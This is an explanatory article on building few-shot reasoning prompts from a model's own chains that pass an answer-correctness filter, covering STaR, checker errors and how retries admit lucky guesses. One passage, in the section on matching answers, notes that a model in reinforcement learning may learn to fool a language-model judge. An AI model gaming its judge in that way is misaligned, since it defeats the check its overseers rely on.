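# Building few-shot reasoning prompts from a model's own correct answers

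## Reasoning chains, worked examples and labelled answers

A few-shot reasoning prompt shows a language model several solved problems, with the working written out, before posing a new one. Either a person or the model can write the working. When the model writes it, the model attempts problems with known answers, a program discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer, and some of the remaining attempts go into the prompt as examples. Many papers since 2024 call this reinforced in-context learning. The name recalls reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, but this method changes only the prompt.

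### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after any stretch of text. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training sets. For years, people usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks without fine-tuning. They put some solved examples into the prompt, added an unsolved one at the end, and let the model continue the text. They called this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so a later prompt without the examples gets no benefit from them.

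Each solved example in the prompt is called an exemplar (papers also use "demonstration" or "shot"). A prompt with several exemplars is few-shot, and one with none is zero-shot. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 exemplars, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once.

"Learning" may not be the right word for what a model does with examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), leans towards the second view and describes in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge the model already has. On that view, it makes more sense to use a model's own solutions as exemplars. They contain nothing the model could not have produced anyway, but they might still steer it towards the better solutions it can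 produce.

### One problem in three forms

Early exemplars contained only a question and its answer, and they worked poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a reasoning chain to each exemplar, which gives the steps that lead from the question to the final answer. A reasoning chain is also called a "rationale" or "chain of thought" (CoT). The table shows their tennis-ball problem, slightly reworded, in the relevant forms.

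| Form | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans holding 3 balls each. How many balls does he own now? The answer is 11. |
| Question, reasoning chain and answer | Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans holding 3 balls each. How many balls does he own now? Two cans of 3 balls make 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| Zero-shot, with an instruction to reason | Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans holding 3 balls each. How many balls does he own now? Let's think step by step. |

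In the first two rows, the tennis ball problem is an exemplar, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the answer-only exemplar, the model answered 27. After the exemplar with a chain, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and correctly answered 9. The last row has no exemplar, so the tennis ball problem is the question the model has to solve, and the closing sentence gets it to write steps first. That sentence comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which then used a second prompt to extract the final answer from the model's output.

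Wei and colleagues tried some variants to see why the steps help. In one, the model produced a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation without any content. In another, the reasoning chain came after the answer. Both did about as well as plain question-and-answer exemplars, which suggests that the content and position of the steps both matter. The model predicts its answer from the text so far, so steps can inform the answer only if they come before it.

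Kojima and colleagues measured all of these prompt styles on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using one OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-002. The model got 10.4% right when asked for the answer outright, and 15.6% with eight answer-only exemplars. The single sentence "Let's think step by step", with no exemplars, raised the score to 40.7%, and eight hand-written exemplars with reasoning chains raised it to 48.7%. So most of the improvement came from getting the model to write steps, and the exemplars added another eight points. With two exemplars instead of eight, the score was 41.3%, hardly better than with the sentence alone. Self-written exemplars should therefore be compared with a zero-shot prompt that asks for reasoning, because an improvement over asking for the answer outright shows very little.

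### Why answers are cheap and reasoning is expensive

A final answer is short, and many questions already have one because whoever set the exam also made an answer key. A program can also mark answers. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) required every solution to end in a boxed answer and set rules for its format, such as writing probabilities as simplified fractions. They also counted 0.5 as equal to 1/2. A script can then compare the boxed answer with the key, however long the solution is.

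Written reasoning takes more work to collect and check than labelled answers. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built GSM8K by hiring freelancers and then a data-labelling company to write problems and explain each solution in their own words. Other workers solved every problem again, and the team repaired or threw out those where the final answers disagreed. A further check on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. These checks compared only the final answers. Two good explanations of the same problem may be worded very differently, so they are harder to check against each other.

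A labelled item is a question with a known final answer but no written reasoning. The method builds its prompts from labelled items, which are plentiful. CommonsenseQA, a large multiple-choice dataset, has questions and answers but no reasoning chains, so Wei and colleagues had to write the chains for their exemplars by hand.

For a single prompt on school arithmetic, having a model write the chains saves little work. Only about eight are needed, and Wei and colleagues call the cost of writing a handful minimal. They thought fine-tuning sets could be prohibitively expensive, and Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the same expense in mind when they trained a model on its own correct chains in *STaR*. Using a model to write exemplars saves more work when there are many kinds of task, since Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy drops when the exemplars are of a different type from the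 questions, so each kind needs its own set. It also helps more when the questions are so hard that only a specialist could write the solutions. The better reason to use a model, though, is probably choice. Someone who writes eight exemplars by hand will use those eight, but someone with several hundred labelled items can run a model to write chains for all of them and then look for the eight that work best.

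### Sampling and temperature

To write a chain, a model has to turn its probabilities into actual tokens, one after another. It can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, and the same prompt then gives the same text every time. Or it can sample, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token i the raw score zᵢ, the probability of drawing it is

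pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 makes them roughly 94% and 6%, and raising it to 2 makes them 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%, so people write greedy decoding as T = 0.

Cobbe and colleagues set the temperature to T = 0 when they wanted a single answer per problem and to T = 0.7 when they wanted 100 varied attempts, having picked both values by trial. Varied attempts matter for collecting correct chains because if greedy decoding fails on a question, repeating it will fail again. If a sampled attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A question that the model gets right one time in five will therefore yield a correct chain within ten tries about 89% of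 the time.

Sampling is also used in self-consistency, where a model answers a new question many times and returns its most common answer. In the figures that Kojima and colleagues collected, Google's PaLM 540B, prompted with hand-written chains, scored 56.9% on GSM8K from one greedy attempt and 74.4% with self-consistency. A gain of that size could easily hide the effect of better exemplars, so two prompts are comparable only if the model gets the same number of attempts with each.

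### Test sets and validation sets

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It is meaningful only when measured on a test set, questions that played no part in building the prompt. Wei and colleagues had two tasks without separate training questions, so they used the first ten questions of each as exemplars and reported accuracy on the rest.

Trying many prompts on the test set and reporting the best score overstates accuracy, even if the exemplars come from elsewhere. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers 200 questions. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will average nearly 57%. On new questions, that prompt will average 50%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, which shrinks the effect but does not remove it. To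 avoid this problem, researchers can compare the prompts on a validation set, which is a separate group of labelled questions, and then run only the best one on the test set, once. CommonsenseQA is already divided this way, with 9,741 training questions, 1,221 development (validation) questions and 1,285 test questions whose answers its makers withhold.

A method that builds prompts from labelled items therefore needs labels both to filter the chains and to compare the prompts. The small label counts advertised in papers do not always include both uses.

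### The benchmarks

Nearly all the experiments use some of the same few public question sets, or benchmarks. GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), has 12,247 questions that call for everyday knowledge, with five options each. BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, has 23 tasks, from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions. They were chosen because the best model at the time did not beat the average human rater on them, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has only 30 problems a year, according to LLM Stats' *AIME 2026*, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA has 448 four-option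 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists in the field scored 65% on it, while skilled outsiders who had the web and spent over half an hour on average scored 34%. Many papers use only its hardest part, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

A filter that checks only final answers lets lucky guesses through, and the answer format affects how often this happens. A random guess is right one time in a thousand on an AIME problem and one time in four on GPQA. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) count eight BBH tasks with only two possible answers. The size of the benchmark also matters. One AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points on a single year's exam, so a difference of two problems is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

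Current models have nearly solved most of these sets. In 2021 the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3% and 7% on MATH. By January 2026 the top score was 96.4% on *MATH 500*, a set of 500 of those problems run by the model-testing company Vals AI. The top scores on the company's *AIME* and *GPQA Diamond* leaderboards were 98.1% in April and 95.5% in September, respectively. Vals AI no longer runs any of the three on new releases. Kazemi and colleagues report that the best models had passed 90% on BBH by early 2025. The older benchmarks are still useful for comparing two prompts on the same model and questions, as long as the model has room to improve. A ten-point gain for a 2022 model is weak evidence of what the same prompt would do for a model that already scores 95%.

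Accuracy figures for self-written exemplars should be read with three questions in mind: whether the filter helps or chains that end in wrong answers would do just as well in the prompt, which chains to use when hundreds pass, and how many labelled items are needed to give a worthwhile choice. The method may also no longer be useful. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that on mathematics, exemplars clearly helped older models such as LLaMA2-7B, but for recent ones such as the larger Qwen2.5 models they mostly served to set the format of the answer. Those exemplars came from the benchmarks' training sets, earlier papers or stronger models, so the result does not settle whether a strong model can still gain from its own correct solutions.

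## How the procedure works, from STaR's training loop to a finished prompt

The prompt-building procedure is mostly STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), the training method of Zelikman and colleagues, with the training left out.

### STaR's training loop

STaR needs a pretrained model, a large set of labelled items and about ten exemplars with hand-written chains. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion weights. For CommonsenseQA, the whole training set served as labelled items. The ten exemplars came from Wei and colleagues, with slight edits to the chains, partly to fix a wrong answer. Each round of the loop then goes like this:

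1. The model reads the exemplars and one labelled question, and writes a single chain and answer by greedy decoding.
2. A program compares the answer with the label and discards the chain if they differ. This rule is the correctness filter.
3. If the chain failed, the model gets the question again with the correct answer marked, and writes a new chain. The program filters this chain too.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on every chain that survived.
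5. The fine-tuned model writes the chains for the next round. The loop ends when accuracy stops improving.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. They added it because the loop stalls without it, since questions that the model keeps getting wrong never supply any training text. One of their questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart". Given the answer, the model only has to produce reasoning that leads to it. An ordinary attempt draws the chain r from p(r | x), where x is the question, while rationalization draws it from p(r | x, y), where y is the label. The researchers delete the hint before fine-tuning, so the training text reads as if the model had found the answer unaided.

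Step 4 always starts from the original model to avoid overfitting (matching the training text so closely that accuracy on new questions suffers). The fine-tuned model from one round is therefore used in the next only to write better chains. Each round produces a set of filtered chains, which can also be used for purposes other than fine-tuning.

Zelikman and colleagues reported these accuracies for GPT-J:

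| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt with reasoning chains | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Much of the rise from 36.6% to 72.5% comes from fine-tuning itself, since fine-tuning on answers alone already gave 60.0%. The reasoning chains account for the other 12 points or so. With them, GPT-J roughly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0%. The figures are probably a little high, because the researchers ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, which for CommonsenseQA means the best on the development set.

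Rationalization helped much more on some tasks than on others. It supplied reasoning chains for 8.5% of the training questions in the final CommonsenseQA run, but only 0.5% on GSM8K. It helped most with adding long numbers. One round raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic because it produced too few correct answers to learn from.

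All of these gains came from changing the model's weights, so they are not direct evidence of how well the same chains would have worked in a prompt. Current models also score far higher.

### The filter as a reward

Zelikman and colleagues also describe STaR as a rough form of reinforcement learning. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. For question xᵢ with label yᵢ, the model writes a chain r̂ᵢ and an answer ŷᵢ. The expected total reward is

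J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. J is simply the number of questions the model can expect to get right. To raise it, a training program needs the gradient of J, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p for any probability p, the gradient works out as

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

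The factor ∇log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) is the adjustment that makes this chain and answer more probable, the same one that ordinary fine-tuning on this text would make. The factor 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is the correctness filter, which is zero for a wrong answer, so that attempt has no effect on the weights. STaR only approximates this formula, because it uses one greedy attempt instead of averaging over random ones, and it takes many training steps on the same batch of chains.

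The number of attempts per question changes what training optimizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, call t the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Training with a plain 0/1 reward maximizes the average of t, while sampling many attempts and averaging over just the correct ones maximizes something close to the average of log t. The slope of log t is 1/t, so a question the model solves one time in ten gets ten times the weight it would under the plain reward. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) also finds that with a 0/1 reward, the model's accuracy on a question scales the update from that question. Prompt-building has a similar levelling effect if the program retries each question until a chain passes and then moves on, because a question that took nine tries contributes one chain, just like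 a question that took one.

STaR discards wrong attempts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) puts it among the methods that gain stability this way but waste a lot of computation on hard problems, where few attempts succeed. Wrong attempts can also carry useful information. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge which of two responses people prefer. Fine-tuning on correct chains alone left its accuracy at 67.4%, about where it had started. Training it to favour the correct chain in pairs of correct and incorrect ones raised accuracy to 73.9%. A prompt that contains only correct chains also lacks this contrast.

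The comparison with reinforcement learning is limited because building a prompt involves no gradient updates, but the sampling carries over. The filtered chains are a sample of what the model writes when it happens to get the answer right. Davis and Recht point out that if the model never gets the answer right, there is nothing to train on. In that case, there are also no chains to put in a prompt.

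### From training data to exemplars

A few months after STaR, *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used filtered chains in a prompt without any fine-tuning. The researchers started with four to six exemplars with hand-written chains. They removed one exemplar, showed PaLM 540B the others, and sampled 1,024 chains for the removed question. They kept the chains that reached the right answer and replaced the hand-written chain with a random one of these. The questions in the prompt stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the reasoning. Accuracy varied a good deal from one chain to another, and the sampled chains often did better than the hand-written ones.

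The name "reinforced in-context learning" comes from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024). *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) describes the method as sampling several chains per question and selecting the correct ones. *From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses as a baseline a version in which the model attempts every labelled question zero-shot, and every question it solves goes into the prompt.

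In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the filter as a scoring function, S(x, r̂, ŷ) = 1(ŷ = y), which is the same 0/1 reward as in STaR. The chain r̂ is an input to S but does not appear on the right-hand side, so its content has no effect on the score.

The details differ from paper to paper, but the general procedure looks like this:

```
Input:   target model M (the model that will answer new questions)
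         labelled items B for building, labelled items V for validation
         starting prompt P: an instruction to reason, or a few exemplars
         k = most tries per item, n = exemplars per prompt,
         c = number of candidate prompts
Output:  a finished prompt

 1.  pool = empty
 2.  for each item in B, with question x and label y:
 3.      repeat up to k times:
 4.          sample a chain r and an answer from M, given P and x
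 5.          extract the final answer and compare it with y
 6.          if they match: add (x, r, y) to pool, go to the next item
 7.  for j = 1 to c:
 8.      choose n exemplars from pool and an order for them: prompt P_j
 9.      measure the accuracy of M on V with prompt P_j
10.  best = the P_j with the highest accuracy
11.  optional: set P = best and start again from step 1
12.  return best
```

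The surviving chains form the exemplar pool, and the retention rate is the share of items with at least one chain in the pool. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B, the retention rate was 86% on mathematics and 63% on logical reasoning.

With a zero-shot start, nobody has to write reasoning chains by hand. Wan and colleagues start this way unless hand-written exemplars already exist. They also let the same labelled items serve as both B and V. This halves the number of labels but makes the validation scores harder to trust, because some of the validation questions will appear in the prompt with their answers. Wan and colleagues kept a separate test set for their final results.

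Dropping fine-tuning makes the method easier to use. Honda and colleagues point out that it needs no training run and works on the best commercial models, whose owners often limit fine-tuning or don't offer it. A bad exemplar is also easy to replace, since that only requires editing some text.

The disadvantage of prompting is that the model has to process the exemplars again for every new question. With 100 to 150 exemplars per prompt, Honda and colleagues' inputs averaged about 42,000 tokens, compared with 2,300 for eight exemplars. A provider can store part of the computation between questions, but the model still has to attend to the whole prompt as it generates each token of the answer. A prompt also has room for far fewer chains than a training set. Even without rationalization, STaR trained on chains for roughly 6,800 CommonsenseQA questions, which is more than anyone puts in a prompt.

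The choice between prompting and fine-tuning can be made after the chains are generated. *InstructRAG* (2024) used one set of self-written chains for both, drawing exemplars from it at random to prompt an unchanged model and also fine-tuning a model on it.

### Six questions, worked through

Suppose B contains the six questions below, the model gets at most two tries at each, and the program accepts an answer only if it is the same number as the label. The chains are invented, but they show the typical outcomes.

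| Question | Label | First try | Second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many are left? | 15 | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15. *Kept* | |
| 2. A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How many minutes does the trip take? | 145 | From 14:40 to 16:40 is 2 hours, plus 25 minutes. The answer is 2 hours 25 minutes. *Rejected* | 2 hours is 120 minutes. 120 + 25 = 145. The answer is 145. *Kept* |
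| 3. A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? | 50 | 20% of 40 is 8. 40 + 8 = 48. The answer is 48. *Rejected* | $40 is 80% of the old price. 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The answer is 50. *Kept* |
| 4. Tom has three times as many marbles as Ann. Together they have 48. How many does Ann have? | 12 | Ann has one of 4 equal parts. 48 ÷ 4 = 12. The answer is 12. *Kept* | |
| 5. A rectangle has a perimeter of 16 and a length of 4. What is its area? | 16 | The perimeter is 16, so the area is 16. The answer is 16. *Kept* | |
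| 6. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5? | 47 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5. 33 + 20 = 53. The answer is 53. *Rejected* | 100 ÷ 3 gives 33 and 100 ÷ 5 gives 20. The answer is 53. *Rejected* |

Question 3 shows the filter working as intended. The model took 20% of the wrong price, the program threw the chain out, and another sample got it right. On question 2 the program made the mistake, treating 2 hours 25 minutes and 145 minutes as different answers. On question 5 the reasoning is nonsense, but the chain passes because the width happens to be 4 as well, which makes the area 16.

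Five of the six questions now have a chain, a retention rate of 83%. Question 6 would drop out unless the model got a hint. If the hint gave the answer, 47, the model might subtract the six multiples of 15 it had counted twice and write 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

If the finished prompt has room for two exemplars, the pool of five allows 20 different prompts, counting order, and the program can try them all on the validation set. A prompt that contains question 5 may lose because it scores worse than the others, but with only a few validation questions it could also win by luck. With 200 chains and eight places there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible prompts, so a search can test only a tiny fraction. Order is worth including in the search. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the same exemplars five times and found that on reasoning tasks, accuracy varied more between orderings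 as the prompt got longer.

### Who writes the chains, and how many tries they get

The exemplars can also come from a stronger model than the target, which would solve more of the labelled items and might explain them better. Chung and colleagues compared these sources by sampling ten chains per question at a temperature of 1.0 from several models. For the weaker models, exemplars in the model's own words worked better than both the solutions that came with the dataset and the chains from a stronger model. They suggest that a model can more easily follow reasoning that resembles its own. The advantage over the dataset's solutions shrank as the target model got better. Their stronger models had only 14 billion weights, against 8 billion for the weaker ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about borrowing chains from a leading commercial model.

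Mahan and colleagues found a related result when training an 8-billion-parameter judge model. It scored 62.6% after training entirely on chains from GPT-4, and 67% to 69% after training on its own chains. It did best, at 71.7%, when GPT-4 wrote the chains for the first round and the judge wrote the later ones. Something similar might work for prompts. A strong model could supply the starting exemplars, and the target model could then write the pool.

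The number of tries has ranged from one in STaR to ten for Chung and colleagues and 1,024 for Wang and colleagues. More tries help most on hard questions, but they also produce more lucky guesses. A model guessing at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of picking the right letter at least once in ten tries. Zelikman and colleagues advised against raising the temperature to collect more chains, because doing so gave them more right answers with wrong reasoning. A low limit on tries therefore makes sense for multiple-choice questions, and a higher one for questions with open numerical answers.

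### Matching the answers

Real checkers make mistakes like the one in the train question. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. Units are one cause they mention. Spacing can also cause a mismatch. *TinyV* (2025) lists a case in which the label was "f(x) = 2 x" and the model wrote "f(x)=2x".

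In their survey *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. In another audit they cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers.

A good checker works in stages. The one in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it into a standard form and compares it with the label as text. If the texts differ, it tests whether the two expressions are mathematically equal. Huang and colleagues add a language model that checks only the answers the rules reject. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and over 98% of the accepted answers were still right.

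When a language model acts as judge in reinforcement learning, the model in training may learn to write things that fool it, as Huang and colleagues observed. Prompt-building carries less of this risk because the weights never change, so the model can't learn to exploit the judge. Wrongly rejecting correct chains also does less harm, since someone who needs eight exemplars can do without 14% of the correct chains.

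According to *General-Reasoner* (2025), wrong rejections are most common when the answer is a list or free text, and they also occur in multiple choice when the model writes out the option instead of its letter. The pool can therefore end up with too few questions of these kinds. Wrong labels are worse, because the filter then rejects every correct chain and keeps any chain that reaches the same wrong answer.

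### Unsolved questions and further rounds

The simplest way to handle a question the model never solves is to leave it out. This tilts the pool towards easy questions, and the new questions may well resemble the hard ones. Rationalization, which Wan and colleagues call infilling, can bring the hard ones back. Honda and colleagues used it for every item from the start. They showed GPT-4.1 each question with its label and asked for an explanation, which took one call per item instead of several. However, the model no longer has to solve anything, and if the label is wrong, it will probably argue for the wrong answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether such exemplars work as well as chains the model found unaided.

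The finished prompt can also serve as the starting prompt for another round, much as STaR's fine-tuned model writes the next training set. The model may now solve questions it failed before, and it writes new chains for the rest. Wan and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, putting all the correct chains from one round into the prompt for the next. Average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 81.6% after one repeat and 82.4% after two. More than two-fifths of that gain came from one task, completing sequences of brackets, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 74.4%. Repeating brought no significant improvement on MATH, on a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, or with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. A second round costs as much as the first, so it is worth checking on the validation set whether the first one helped before running another.

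## What a correct final answer says about the reasoning before it

In the worked example, a chain that confused a rectangle's area with its perimeter passed the correctness filter because both were 16. The number of such chains in a pool depends on how often the model reasons well and how often bad reasoning still reaches the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that chains ending in correct answers are better than those ending in wrong ones. Some arithmetic shows how much better they are, and when the difference is too small to rely on.

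### The odds that a kept chain is sound

Call a chain sound if its steps are valid and together lead to the answer. Let s be the probability that a sampled chain is sound, and g the probability that an unsound chain still ends in the right answer. Suppose also that sound chains always get the answer right. Then the model can reach a correct answer by reasoning soundly, with probability s, or by reasoning badly and getting lucky, with probability (1 − s)g. Adding these gives

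P(correct) = s + (1 − s)g

and by Bayes' rule, the share of correct-answer chains that are sound is

P(sound | correct) = s / (s + (1 − s)g)

If bad reasoning is no better than a random guess, g is 1 divided by the number of possible answers. The table gives results for a question where half the chains are sound and a hard question where one in twenty is.

| Possible answers | g | Kept chains that are sound, s = 0.5 | Kept chains that are sound, s = 0.05 |
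|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 67% | 10% |
| Four | 0.25 | 80% | 17% |
| Five | 0.2 | 83% | 21% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 98% |

Keeping only the chains that reach the correct answer multiplies the odds that a chain is sound by 1/g, where g is the chance that an unsound chain reaches that answer anyway. If unsound chains land at random on one of five options, g is 1/5, so even odds become 5 to 1 and odds of 1 to 19 become 5 to 19. The filter always raises the share of sound chains, but on a hard multiple-choice question most of the chains it keeps are still unsound.

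Sound reasoning chains sometimes end in a wrong answer, usually through a slip in the last calculation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed that sound chains reach the right answer with probability α and unsound ones with probability β. They proved that rewarding answers alone favours sound reasoning on average as long as α is greater than β. Filtering a prompt's examples by their answers multiplies the odds that a chain is sound by α/β. Training applies the reward repeatedly, so on their analysis the share of sound chains keeps growing. Someone building a prompt usually filters once, so a small gap between α and β brings only a small improvement.

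Nobody observes s directly, but accuracy gives a rough estimate of it. If p is the model's accuracy on one try per question, then s = (p − g)/(1 − g), and the share of kept chains that are sound is

P(sound | correct) = (p − g) / (p(1 − g))

GPT-J began STaR with an accuracy of 36.6% on CommonsenseQA. The questions have five options, so g = 0.2, and about 57% of the chains it kept in the first round would have been sound. That estimate is probably too high, since Zelikman and colleagues note that a model can score about 30% without any reasoning by using simple cues, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question. With g = 0.3, the estimate drops to 26%. By the same formula, 96% of the kept chains would be sound for a model that gets 90% on a four-option test, so lucky guesses are mainly a problem for weak models and for the hardest questions a strong model faces.

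### Why retries add lucky guesses

Sampling again until a chain passes raises the retention rate, but it doesn't make the chains that pass more likely to be sound. For the hard question with five options, where s = 0.05 and g = 0.2, a single try gives the right answer with probability p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. Ten tries give at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − 0.24)¹⁰, or 94%, but the first chain to pass is still sound only 21% of the time, whichever try it came from. Ten tries therefore leave the pool with a sound chain about 19% of the time and a lucky guess about 74% of the time. With two options, the chance of a right answer within ten tries is over 99.9%, but nine in ten of the kept chains are unsound.

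The effect on a whole pool can be large. Suppose a pool has 100 five-option questions, 50 easy (s = 0.9) and 50 hard (s = 0.05), and the program keeps the first chain that passes for each question.

| | One try per question | Up to ten tries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions with a chain | 46 | 50 |
| Hard questions with a chain | 12 | 47 |
| Share of the pool that is unsound | 18% | 39% |

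The retention rate rises from 58% to 97%, but the share of bad chains more than doubles. A high retention rate on multiple-choice questions is therefore no evidence of a good pool.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming, where tests serve as the answer key. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in the HumanEval benchmark, then ran the programs that passed its tests through a much larger set of hidden tests. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. When the researchers penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the computation used. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones and followed the requested naming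 style less closely. A prompt needs only a few exemplars, so its builder can drop any question that took many tries, unlike a programmer who needs every task solved.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result, that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. Both can be true because they concern different quantities. A stronger model's mistakes may be more plausible, which raises g, but the model also makes fewer of them, which raises s. If s goes from 0.5 to 0.9 while g doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of kept chains that are sound still rises from 83% to 96%. However, a value of g measured on one model may be wrong for the next.

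Raising the temperature makes things worse if it lowers s. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 in place of rationalization, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained on greedy chains alone. In arithmetic, where the working has a fixed layout, the model's chains drifted into nonsense and it stopped improving. These results come from fine-tuning, and a few bad chains in a prompt may do less damage than a training set full of them.

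### Faulty chains that passed

Zelikman and colleagues printed some of the faulty chains that ended in correct answers on CommonsenseQA. One question is what someone might get from learning about science. The chain starts from the premise that the answer must be something one would get from learning about science, adds that learning about science would increase knowledge, and concludes that the answer is "increased knowledge". It gives no reason to prefer this to "see things differently", another option. A second question is what small thing a singer has when he catches his foot on a wire on stage. The chain starts from the premise that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, which already assumes the answer it reaches, "stumble".

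These chains at least stay on the subject. Another chain answers a question about where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, and its only argument for "tree" is that squirrels are not small dogs. Zelikman and colleagues expected correct answers with bad reasoning to be more common on tasks where a guess is likely to be right, such as yes-or-no questions. They left how to filter out bad reasoning on those tasks as an open problem.

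Questions with open-ended answers should be safer, though less so when the model already has partial access to the answer. *Self-Explore* (2024) argues that when the answer can be any number, a correct one strongly indicates reasoning without errors. The last row of the first table supports this, but only for a model that guesses blindly. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model with 4 billion weights answer competition problems without any reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. The right answer was among them for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four blind guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably seen many of the answers in training, though they note that their evidence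 is only correlational. A model with partial access to the answer can reach it through bad reasoning far more often than one time in a thousand.

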